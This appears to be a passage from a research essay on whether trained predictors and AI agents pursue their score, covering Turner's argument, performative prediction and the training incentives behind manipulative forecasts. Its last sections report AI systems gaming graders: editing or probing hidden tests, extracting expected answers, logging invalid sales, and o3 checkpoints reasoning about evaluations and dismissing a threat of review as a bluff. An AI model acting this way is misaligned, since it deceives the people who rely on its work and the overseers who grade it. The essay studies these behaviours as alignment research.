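This makes Turner's argument less reassuring for predictors than for robots. Training the robot strengthens something that goes along with reward, getting trash into cans, and a robot that wants this will clean. A predictor's score goes along with a match between forecasts and outcomes, and a predictor that wants this match may get it by changing the outcomes. Nothing in the update requires the predictor to want the match, but the narrow claim that models won't value the stored number does not rule out the forecaster described in the theorems.

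### A record that will be false

When the recorded outcome is wrong, the most accurate forecast may not get the highest score. Suppose a forecaster believes that a campaign has a 0.70 chance of reaching its target, but knows that the site's staff will enter "success" either way. A client asks for the chance that the campaign will actually reach its target, and nobody else will see the answer in time to act on it. Because the entry is certain to be "success", a truthful forecaster would answer 0.70 and score 0.91 under the quadratic rule, while one that maximizes its score would answer 1.0 and score 1.

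An answer of 0.70 is good evidence against score maximization, if the predictor has modeled the situation correctly and isn't choosing its answer to look good to a tester. An answer of 1.0 is harder to interpret, because the predictor may have learned to forecast database entries. In that case it is giving its actual forecast, but of something the client didn't ask about. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues would call the database the predictor's "camera".

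Two more cases help separate the possibilities. In the first, the record is accurate, but a fault in the scoring program gives full marks to any forecast of exactly 0. In the second, the record and the program both work, but the site publishes the forecast p, which changes the chance of success to 0.56 + 0.2p.

| Predictor | Ordinary campaign | False record | Faulty scoring program | Published forecast |
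|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful about the campaign | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Truthful about the record | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Maximizes the score as the rule defines it | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.767 |
| Maximizes the number the computer stores | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.767 |

Only the last predictor will give up accuracy entirely for a high number, so it corresponds to the diner who takes the reward and leaves the pizza. Turner's claim, read strictly, is that training won't produce this predictor. The theorems' prediction of manipulation applies both to it and to the predictor above it.

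The false-record test works only if the model saw no false records of that kind in training. Suppose the training data contained many campaigns with a recognizable sign that the entry would be "success" regardless of the outcome. Forecasting 1.0 instead of 0.70 for them would gain 0.09 per case, more than thirty times what a score maximizer gains by exaggerating a published forecast. Training would teach any capable model to say 1.0 in such cases, whatever its aims, so a tester couldn't learn from the answer whether the model pursues the score. The tester would therefore have to describe the false record in the question.

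### Would seeking reward do better?

Paul Christiano made the selection argument more forcefully in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything. But he argued that a system that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because choosing for reward does better whenever the two lead to different actions. Gradient descent should therefore favor policies that choose for reward over time.

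Turner answered that training need not reach the policy with the most reward. An agent explores only some of the possible actions, and a sufficiently reflective one may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about, as people avoid an addictive drug. Christiano replied that limited exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought rough agreement early in training could be enough. An agent might come to care about the task first, and by the time it found a way to get reward without doing the task, it might understand itself well enough to avoid it.

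Lukas Finnveden then made a distinction that seems right. Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task differ only in rare, dramatic cases, such as seizing control of the reward, but less so if they differ slightly almost everywhere. When people rate a model's answers, for instance, the model can nearly always get a slightly higher rating by working out what the rater will like. Training then keeps reinforcing pursuit of the rating, and an early tendency to pursue the task has to persist despite that pressure on every example.

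Christiano's argument has a different result for a predictor trained on recorded outcomes. Small errors in the database push the predictor to forecast the records instead of the campaigns, but they don't push it to seek a high score, because doing so wouldn't improve its score any further when the entries are already fixed.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, described how an agent might become interested in reward. Suppose engineers give the agent its reward as one of its inputs. A curious agent notices that this number varies with its own behavior and eventually considers whether to try to increase it. Even if it decides not to, a small change to the network that reversed that decision would bring more reward, so training would make that change.

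Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, objected that policy gradients only strengthen what the agent has actually tried, so if it never answers yes, there is no such behavior to strengthen. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, doubted this. He argued that if some parameter already affects how much the network attends to reward, the gradient will increase it. Turner replied that this assumes the network already contains such a parameter, in a form that training can easily enlarge. Before that happens, simpler habits will usually produce the available reward, so a new motive would add little.

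A pure predictor doesn't fit the start of Wei Dai's story, because its loss is not among its inputs. But a language model might skip that stage, because its training text includes a lot about training and scoring, and it can represent the idea of a high score without having received one as input.

### Gwern's objections

The writer Gwern, a persistent critic of the essay, argues that even the narrowed claim is false in any substantive sense, because a model-free method can produce a model that optimizes reward. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. He begins with a case that fits Turner's claim. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pick the left lever. When the experimenter swaps the levers, it keeps picking left until slow retraining changes its choice.

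Now the experimenter trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, in the same way. This time the experimenter occasionally swaps the levers and gives the network its history of rewards as input. After training, with the parameters frozen, the network responds to a swap by picking the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switching. It has learned to estimate from its recent rewards whether a swap has occurred. REINFORCE contains no model of the environment, but it has produced a network that behaves as if it had one and used it to get reward. Gwern compares this to evolution, which produced people capable of planning through a process that involves no planning.

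This example shows that a simple training method can produce a system that is not simple. It is less clear that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. The whole task is to pull the rewarded lever, so the network cannot get reward without doing the task, and it may use reward only as evidence about which lever to pull.

The same ambiguity would arise for a predictor. Suppose engineers trained one on hundreds of crowdfunding sites that record outcomes differently, and showed it its last hundred scores on each site. The best model would infer each site's recording practice from the scores and adjust its forecasts without retraining. It would respond closely to its scores, but it might use them only to learn what the site counts as success.

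Gwern's other objection concerns model-based methods, and his main case is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, and a trained network estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Gwern argues that with enough search, the program would reach the end of every line of play, and the true results would replace all the estimates. He concludes that the network is only a shortcut for a search that optimizes reward. He also points out that Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

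Turner answered that reward is still not AlphaZero's target in his sense. The network learned its estimates from past rewards, and the combined system might be pursuing something that used to accompany reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if most of the program's strength came from searching directly over the reward.

Gwern is right about the limiting case of unlimited search, and his example of the sacrificed territory shows that real programs can discard at least some proxies. But the example can't show that they pursue reward rather than winning, because in these games the reward records whether the program won. AlphaZero's search covers only legal moves, so it never evaluates a plan for getting the reward without winning.

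The more important consequence for predictors is that engineers can supply the missing search themselves. They might generate a hundred candidate forecasts, estimate the score each would get if the site published it, and publish the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates accounted for the donors' reactions, the system would be built to maximize the score, even if the network inside it were perfectly truthful. Turner's argument is about what training puts into a network, so it wouldn't apply to such a system.

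### Selection by developers

A reply from May 2023 accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximize reward. But it argues that researchers who develop reinforcement-learning methods optimize for reward themselves. They want systems that get high reward in many domains with little data and computing power, and they keep the methods that produce such systems. The reply's example is Dreamer, a very general method that its developers worked hard to make effective. The reply's author predicts that an agent trained with Dreamer to find cheese in a maze would behave more like a true reward maximizer than the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, who needed only a method good enough to produce agents they could study.

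The objection is correct that producing a model involves more than gradient descent. A disposition that one training run doesn't favor could still spread if developers kept choosing the runs that produced it. But choosing runs by score favors score-seeking only where score-seeking raises the score. For crowdfunding predictors, score-seeking gives no advantage on finished campaigns, and its advantage on published forecasts is so small that developers would struggle to detect it.

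Developers also select for things other than the score. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler described developers, training systems and trained agents as having distinct purposes. He argued against treating AI systems as reward-seekers on the grounds that developers vary them and choose among them. A developer who noticed a predictor exaggerating would presumably discard it even if it scored well. So whether developers' selection favors score-seeking depends on which behavior they measure and how much of it they can see.

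### The later essay and the two senses of "reward"

By 2025, researchers and users had reported many cases of reward hacking by language models, and Gwern cited such behavior in Claude models as proof that they optimize reward. Turner replied on 19 December 2025 with the essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He wrote that he had almost conceded the point, and had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong, before deciding that the word "reward" had misled him too.

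Turner separates two kinds of behavior that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. For example, it writes code that contains the expected test answers instead of the function a user asked for. In reward optimization, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum value. Turner says that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, while his 2022 essay was about reward optimization. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never rewrote its reward function, but he acknowledges that tampering is only one form of reward optimization and that nobody knows how to test reliably for the others. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be pursuing reward, or it might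 be using a loose phrase for doing well.

The distinction is a fair reading of the 2022 essay, which discussed reward buttons and wireheading at length. But it doesn't help much with the problem of manipulative forecasts. A predictor that announces 0.767 when its actual estimate is 0.713 gets a better score in an unintended way, without tampering with the scoring program. Turner's classification counts this as specification gaming, so he could be entirely right about reward optimization and the theorems could still predict the forecast correctly. What the theorems assume is very close to what one reader of the later essay said he had always meant by "get reward": doing things that would make an untampered reward function return a higher value.

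Turner also withdrew part of his original case. In 2022 he argued that a model has no concept of reward early in training, so training has no thoughts of reward to strengthen. He was imagining a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has already learned the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, so he now thinks training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts. He gives two other reasons for considering reward optimization more likely than he used to. Models may have picked up a stereotype of clever AI systems that always chase reward, and come to act it out. It would also probably be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

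He still predicts that reward optimizers won't arise spontaneously, but he says a credible published demonstration of one would prove him wrong. After standard reinforcement learning, and without instructions to maximize reward, the system would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time in varied settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and an exaggerated forecast would not count.

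### What becomes of the two conclusions

If Turner's claim is true, training a predictor on a scoring rule is not enough reason to expect it to manipulate outcomes. Anyone who expects manipulation would also have to explain how training strengthened computations that choose a report for its effect on the score, even though such computations never improved forecasts of recorded outcomes. Manipulation remains possible, because a predictor might generalize from matching outcomes to bringing about outcomes that are easy to match. This is more plausible for a language model that already understands scoring and has gone through reinforcement learning, which is also the case where Turner has become less confident in the claim.

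The claim doesn't support the other conclusion, that the predictor will be honest where its forecast has no influence, because that conclusion also assumed the predictor wants a high score. Without that desire, the predictor is still accurate on campaigns like those in its training data, but the scoring rule gives it no incentive to be honest about anything else. The claim also doesn't rule out the promoter, which wants campaigns to succeed and isn't a reward optimizer.

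The ARC researcher who commented on *Four usages of loss in AI* thinks gradient descent could plausibly find either a system that reasons explicitly about how to achieve a low loss or one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals at all. A safety plan that depends on either possibility is therefore unreliable. A client who wants to trust the crowdfunding predictor's answer of 0.70 when the record will show "success" needs evidence about how that predictor behaves in such cases, and neither the scoring rule nor Turner's argument provides it.

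## Whether training rewards influence or only accuracy

A predictor could learn manipulation directly if training ever reinforced a forecast because of its effect on the outcome. If training reinforces forecasts only for matching the outcome, manipulation must come from something else, such as how the model generalizes. Which case applies depends on the training method and can mostly be worked out with calculus.

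### Two gradients

The average score of a published forecast p is S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p), where f(p) is the outcome's probability when p is published. The forecast affects this score both as the report being scored and by setting the outcome's probability. A training method may respond to both effects or only to the first.

Suppose the crowdfunding site trains its predictor on live campaigns. It publishes p, waits for the outcome y, works out how S(p, y) would have changed if p had been slightly different, and adjusts p accordingly. The outcome has already happened, so the calculation treats y as a fixed number. Successes occur with probability f(p), so the average push on the forecast is

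g′(p)(f(p) − p).

Under the quadratic rule, at a forecast of 0.70, each success pushes the forecast up by 0.6 and each failure pushes it down by 1.4. These pushes cancel when 70 of every 100 campaigns succeed. The average push is upward when the forecast is below 0.70 and downward when it is above, so the forecast settles at the fixed point of 0.70.

Treutlein and Hudson call this a stop-gradient, after a programming instruction that lets a calculation use a number while ignoring how the number depends on the model's parameters. Training on live campaigns doesn't require that instruction, because the computer receives each outcome as a 0 or 1, with no formula linking it to the forecast.

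A method that improves S(p, f(p)) as a whole also counts the change in the outcome. Its push is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The extra term is the reward for influence. For the campaign, the accuracy term is 1.12 − 1.6p and the influence term is 0.4p − 0.2, where p is the forecast. At p = 0.70, the accuracy term is 0 and the influence term is +0.08, so the forecast keeps rising. It stops at 0.767, where the two terms, −0.107 and +0.107, cancel.

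In the bank example, the two methods can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose the newspaper first forecasts a 0.55 chance of a run, which makes the true chance 0.538. Ordinary training lowers the forecast in small steps to 0.1, where the bank is probably safe. The full gradient raises the forecast from 0.55 to 1, a prediction of certain collapse.

Ordinary training doesn't always settle. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it converges to a nearby fixed point if the steps are small and the forecast's influence there is weak enough, which with two outcomes means that the slope of f at that point is below 1. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example where training doesn't converge. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. Patients of a certain type die 90 per cent of the time without that care and 20 per cent of the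 time with it. Forecasts below the threshold are therefore too low, and training raises them. Forecasts above it are too high, and training lowers them, so the forecast fluctuates around 70 per cent.

With small training steps under the quadratic rule, the updates balance when about 71 per cent of these patients go without extra care and 70 per cent of the whole group die. A score maximizer would announce exactly 70 per cent every time, so none of the patients would get extra care and 90 per cent would die.

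### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, name two points where training can end up. A forecast p is performatively optimal if no other forecast scores higher once each forecast's own effect on the outcome is counted, meaning that p maximizes S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other forecast would score higher on the outcomes that p* produces, meaning that p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)). Under a strictly proper rule, the best response to f(p*) is to report f(p*), so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where f(p*) = p*. For the campaign, 0.70 is stable and 0.767 is optimal.

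If a site retrains its predictor from scratch every year on the previous year's live campaigns, its forecasts move toward the stable forecast, by the same steps as the predictor that tries to guess its own announcement. This happens even though no person or model in the process compares possible futures.

The same distinction appears in the theory of regret, which measures how much better a rival forecaster could have done. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the rival on the outcomes that the predictor's own forecasts caused. They prove, under mild conditions, that average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when average forecasting error does. By this measure, the campaign predictor's regret is zero when it forecasts 0.70 and 0.0028 per campaign when it forecasts 0.767. Other researchers judge the rival on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. By their measure, regret is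 0.0027 at 0.70 and zero at 0.767. So a predictor guaranteed to have no regret may be honest or manipulative, depending on which definition is used.

### Which methods reward influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define an incentive for a behavior as present if the behavior would improve performance. They call the incentive revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to act on it at above-chance rates, and hidden otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behavior is too hard to learn or because of bad luck.

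| Training method | What drives the forecast | Where the campaign forecast ends | Incentive to influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed past data | Accuracy on recorded outcomes | 0.65 on past campaigns; published forecasts left open | Absent |
| Online gradient training on observed outcomes | g′(p)(f(p) − p) | 0.70 | Present but hidden |
| Policy gradient, with each published forecast's score as the reward | g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p) | 0.767 | Revealed |
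| Selection among whole learning algorithms by accumulated score | Total score, including effects on later forecasts | 0.767, if campaigns don't affect one another | Revealed |

The first row covers the pretraining of language models, where the text is already written and steering gives no advantage.

In the third row, the predictor's forecasts vary a little at random, and training makes each one more likely in proportion to its score. If the site publishes a forecast of 0.75 and more donors give as a result, the extra successes raise that forecast's score. This method works without knowledge of f, but it is slow. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the method subtracts the average score to reduce noise, the upward push at 0.70 takes roughly 10,000 campaigns to reach twice its standard error. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, which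 estimates a separate value for each possible forecast and picks the highest, would also end at the performative optimum.

Whether policy-gradient training rewards influence depends on whether it compares different published forecasts together with the different outcomes they led to. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model states a probability for each option, draws one option at random according to those probabilities, and receives 1 if the draw is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it had stated for that option. The average update is exactly half the one that ordinary training on the Brier score would make. If the site published the stated probabilities, this scheme would not reward influence, because training reinforces the random draw and donors would see the probabilities instead. The paper also mentions Laya, a system that adds random noise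 to its forecast and rewards the noisy version with a strictly proper score. If a site published those noisy forecasts, training would reward their influence.

### Selection can reveal what gradient descent hides

Krueger and colleagues built very small tests for the fourth row. In one, a predictor repeatedly guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so guessing zero for both minimizes its expected error at that step. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by the first number's full variance one step later, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

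Ordinary gradient descent passes the test. The update to each guess reflects only that guess's own error, so it always pushes the second guess back toward zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, varies settings such as the learning rate, and at intervals replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. They ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. With this outer loop, learners could fail the test at high rates, even though the loss function had not changed. A learner whose guess happened to be above 0.5 faced an easier problem on the last step, so the outer loop copied it.

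A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent played each round against its own previous move, so cooperating improved its next reward. The designers set the agent to value only the current reward, which should have made it defect every time. Learners with the outer loop sometimes cooperated, and so did some trained by Q-learning. A predictor that engineers intend to be myopic may therefore not be, depending on parts of the training procedure that seem unrelated to its time horizon.

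The third experiment simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shift with what it shows them. Recommenders trained with the outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger shifts, and changed the user base more for the same level of performance. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation, so the experiment measures how much selection increases the shift and gives little evidence about how common the problem is in real recommenders.

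The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that makes the next step easier has moved on before it can benefit. This worked in the two small tests but not in the recommender. Context swapping would not help with the crowdfunding campaign, because exaggerating improves the forecaster's score on that same forecast, before the forecaster could be moved to another copy.

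The designers deliberately made these tests easy to fail, to be sure that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. The benefit was large and a learner could find it by chance, whereas the gain in the campaign example is tiny. Selection could realistically produce manipulation where influence is strong, or where developers compare systems over a very large number of live forecasts.

### Competition that cancels the gain

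Hudson lists four routes by which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though no engineer propagated gradients through the outcome: selection, including economic competition between AI systems; search inside the model for high-scoring forecasts; generalization from past data to a setting where the model has influence; and development methods that don't use gradients. He proposes changing what the score rewards.

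He scores several predictors together. Each receives an ordinary strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores, so the total is always zero. With two predictors under the quadratic rule, the unpredictability of the outcome lowers both scores equally and drops out of the difference. The first predictor's expected score is then

(p₂ − f)² − (p₁ − f)²,

where f is the true chance after publication. Suppose the crowdfunding site publishes the average of two forecasts and one predictor reports 0.70. If the other reports 0.767, the campaign's chance rises to about 0.707, but the exaggerating predictor loses about 0.0036 to its rival. Making the campaign more predictable no longer earns it anything.

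Hudson's own theorem concerns a client who uses forecasts to choose between actions. In the earlier example, the client wants an event that has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B, and a lone forecaster gains by reporting 0.2 for A so that the client picks B. With two forecasters, the client believes the more favorable forecast for each action. If one forecaster lies about A, the client still sees the other's 0.5 and takes A, and the liar loses 0.09. Both lying isn't an equilibrium, because the client would take B and both would score zero, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A.

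He proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and that all forecasters report honestly about that action. Reporting honestly about the rejected actions doesn't lower a forecaster's score, but the rule doesn't strictly require it. He also proves that no other kind of rule can do this while treating all outcomes alike, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, but it is less of a worry when both forecasts come from the same model.

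Hudson tested the rule in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client chose each action with a probability that depended on its predicted usefulness. Hudson trained the models on a logarithmic loss, using a gradient that included the effect of their predictions on the client's choice. This is the full gradient from the crowdfunding example, applied to conditional forecasts.

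Models trained without the zero-sum rule became the most accurate about whichever action the client took, because they steered the client toward predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the client's utility stopped improving at about the same time. The errors reinforced themselves, because the worse a model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by steering the client away from it. Models trained with the zero-sum rule kept improving on both kinds of accuracy, and the client did better.

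A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the gradient through the client's choice made them steer less, and so did competition against an identical frozen copy. The two treatments had almost the same effect because subtracting the copy's score adds −f′(p)g(p) to the gradient, which cancels the influence term and leaves only the accuracy term. A variant that drew two slightly different predictions from the same model removed the steering faster and more thoroughly than removing the gradient did, but its advantage over the frozen copy was not statistically significant.

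This is good evidence that a gradient containing the influence term produces steering, and that training can undo the steering. Hudson had to add the term manually, so this isn't evidence that ordinary training produces steering.

### Language models trained to forecast

Developers now train language models to forecast using reinforcement learning with a scoring rule as the reward, a combination that could in principle reward influence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters reads a question about an event, gives a probability p̂, and receives a reward of −(p̂ − y)² once the outcome y is known. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from such training at 5 to 10 per cent.

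Whether training can reward influence depends on the questions used. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, events that have already resolved supply training labels automatically. A developer can hide the answer, ask for a forecast and score it immediately. The forecast can't change an outcome that is already settled, so f is constant, f′(p) is zero and the policy gradient contains no influence term. Reinforcement learning on resolved questions therefore rewards only accuracy, however long it runs, as supervised training on the same questions would.

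The survey contrasts this with *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment that uses questions still open when the model answers them. The model searches for evidence, states a probability, and gets the negative Brier score as its reward after the event. Its developers trained the model for eight consecutive days, saved a copy after each day, and tested every copy on the same 500 questions. They report that training improved the forecasts. Because each forecast precedes the event, it could affect the outcome, but only if it reaches someone who acts on it, and a training run doesn't require anyone to publish the forecasts.

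FutureWorld also uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. An open question has only one outcome, so all the answers in a group are scored against it. If the crowdfunding site published one of the sampled forecasts and this raised the campaign's chance of success, the scores of similar forecasts would change about equally. Comparing them would then remove the benefit, much as Hudson's rule does. Under the quadratic rule, if the forecasts are spread evenly around their average, the average update is proportional to the accuracy term alone, and the forecast settles at 0.70. Hudson's cancellation may therefore sometimes arise unintentionally, although he expected that incentives for honesty would not arise that way.

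This holds only for the simple version of GRPO. The standard version divides each comparison by the spread of scores within the group. When the sampled forecasts lie close together, each success then raises the forecast as much as each failure lowers it. For campaigns that succeed 70 per cent of the time, successes outnumber failures, so the forecast drifts toward certainty of success, even if every outcome was fixed beforehand.

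That may be one cause of a problem described in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, where models trained on outcomes for long enough may start to give forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. *Advancing Event Forecasting* treats such forecasts as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly, and suggests remedies such as stopping training early. A score maximizer would exaggerate its campaign forecasts too, so exaggeration alone is poor evidence that a model is trying to influence anything.

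Two other reward designs would matter more if a developer used them on published forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to maximize the expected sum of its negative Brier scores over a series of forecast dates. Its analysis shows that this is equivalent to minimizing two kinds of error, one from missing information and the other from reporting information badly. The equivalence holds as long as the forecasts don't affect the events. If they did, the model could also raise the total by making an event easier to predict, so training would reward early forecasts that made later ones easier.

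*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards answers to free-form questions with a Brier-type score plus a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. Adding the bonus improved accuracy over the Brier score alone and left the Brier score on the validation questions equally good. The bonus does not harm calibration on resolved questions. The project used only the Brier score for yes-or-no questions. But if a site added the bonus when scoring a published campaign forecast, and counted any forecast above 50 per cent as predicting success, the influence term at a forecast of 0.70 would grow from 0.08 to 0.28, and the highest-scoring forecast would rise from 0.767 to 0.933.

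### Influence that training never rewarded

A predictor might also choose outputs partly for their consequences because of a mistake in its reasoning, even if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Steven Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, imagines that engineers ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", and then train it on articles about whatever material it named. The system is considering pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while those about hematite tend to be clear. If the system judges each answer by how coherent the whole story would be, including the later articles, it may say hematite because those articles are easier to predict.

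A commenter called interstice replied, much as Langosco's critic did, that gradient descent weakens whatever produces a bad prediction, even if that prediction makes later text easier to predict. The model would drift into some self-consistent set of predictions, but training would not push it toward the set that is easiest to get right.

That is the stop-gradient argument in words, and Byrnes largely accepted it. He also conceded that the preference for hematite is illogical. If a system learns that the answer "pyrite" leads to confusing articles, it should raise its estimate of seeing confusing articles and leave its estimate of "pyrite" unchanged. But he still claimed that a system reasoning by rules of thumb will sometimes adjust the wrong estimate, as people do. When a model trains on recorded text, its answers don't determine what comes next, so this error might never show and training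 might not correct it. The error could then appear once the engineers began to choose articles by the model's answers.

The mechanism is plausible, but it would produce occasional distortion rather than steady pursuit of a high score. Byrnes presented the post as brainstorming and asked readers to test whether existing language models behave this way.

We can infer even less from the update rule about a model that has learned to reason about its situation. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a predictor trained with a stop-gradient might still change the world to *find* a fixed point, for instance where no accurate forecast would otherwise exist.

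Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained model may optimize a different objective on new predictions, and this applies to both gradients. A predictor that learned to forecast 0.70 on live campaigns might be reporting fixed points, or it might have memorized what happens to campaigns of that kind. These two predictors would give different forecasts on a question about a bank. A predictor trained by policy gradient to forecast 0.767 might be maximizing its score, or it might have learned to add seven points. On a campaign that was likely to fail, the score maximizer would lower its forecast, while the other predictor would still raise it.

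## Evidence on whether trained models pursue their score

To test whether a trained model pursues its score, researchers need a situation in which the highest-scoring output differs from the one the task requires, preferably a situation that training did not cover. The CoinRun experiments created such a situation by moving the coin. This is harder with a capable language model, because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

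### Three reasons to cheat

Suppose engineers ask a coding agent to repair a program, and it instead edits the unit tests, the small automatic checks used to judge whether the repair worked. It may do this out of habit, because training rewarded editing test files. It may be trying to pass the check, in which case it would do whatever it predicted the grader (the program or model that scores its work) would accept. Or it may be pursuing reward itself, with passing the check only as a means.

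| Why the agent edits the tests | If it learns that only coding style counts | If it could raise its recorded reward without passing any check |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still edits the tests | Ignores the opportunity |
| Wants to pass the check | Works on its style | Ignores the opportunity |
| Wants reward as such | Works on its style | Takes the opportunity |

Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that wants reward for its own sake. The theorems require only a forecaster that chooses its report based on what it expects the rule to reward, and an agent that wants to pass the check already does this. For predictors, then, the most useful evidence is what a model does when its beliefs about grading change.

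### How often models cheat

Counts of cheating are the easiest evidence to get. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

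METR's time horizon estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on whether it counts these attempts as failures or successes. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gives 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

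Models also cheat outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a model reaches its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. According to *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models score well on the reward they can observe and worse on hidden safety objectives, even without training on the tasks. The paper adds that apparently safe behavior sometimes comes from misunderstanding the task, so a lack of cheating can be ambiguous evidence too.

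We can't use these counts to tell the rows of the table apart, but the models' written reasoning helps a little. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes from such reasoning that the systems cheat despite knowing that it goes against what users intend. That rules out an honest mistake about the task, but not a habit, since a system can recognize a habit as unwelcome and still have it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the reason agents most often wrote down for joining a July 2026 security incident was to learn how their scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

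### Models that reason about their graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this kind of reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. They focused on part of the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 model its capabilities, before any safety training. They compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in the run).

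On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training run included no alignment environments. The remark never appeared on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. The model also searched more often for an assumed grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in at least one environment metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

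One comparison suggests that the model was responding to incentives. The researchers gave it a quiz and told it either that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment or that scoring below the threshold would. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over the run only in the version where a high score blocked deployment. If this reasoning were just a verbal habit, it would presumably have increased in both versions.

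But more reasoning about graders did not come with more successful cheating. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, and in a test where the model could falsify a safety survey, its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, cites the low hacking rate and doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming.

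*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* puts the score in conflict with the instruction more directly. The prompt asks for one kind of number but includes a hint that a different kind is rewarded. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3 did. This gap remained when the researchers reworded the instructions, and renaming the reward field had little effect. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then exploited it. The model still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned or would lead people to review its reasoning. In some cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

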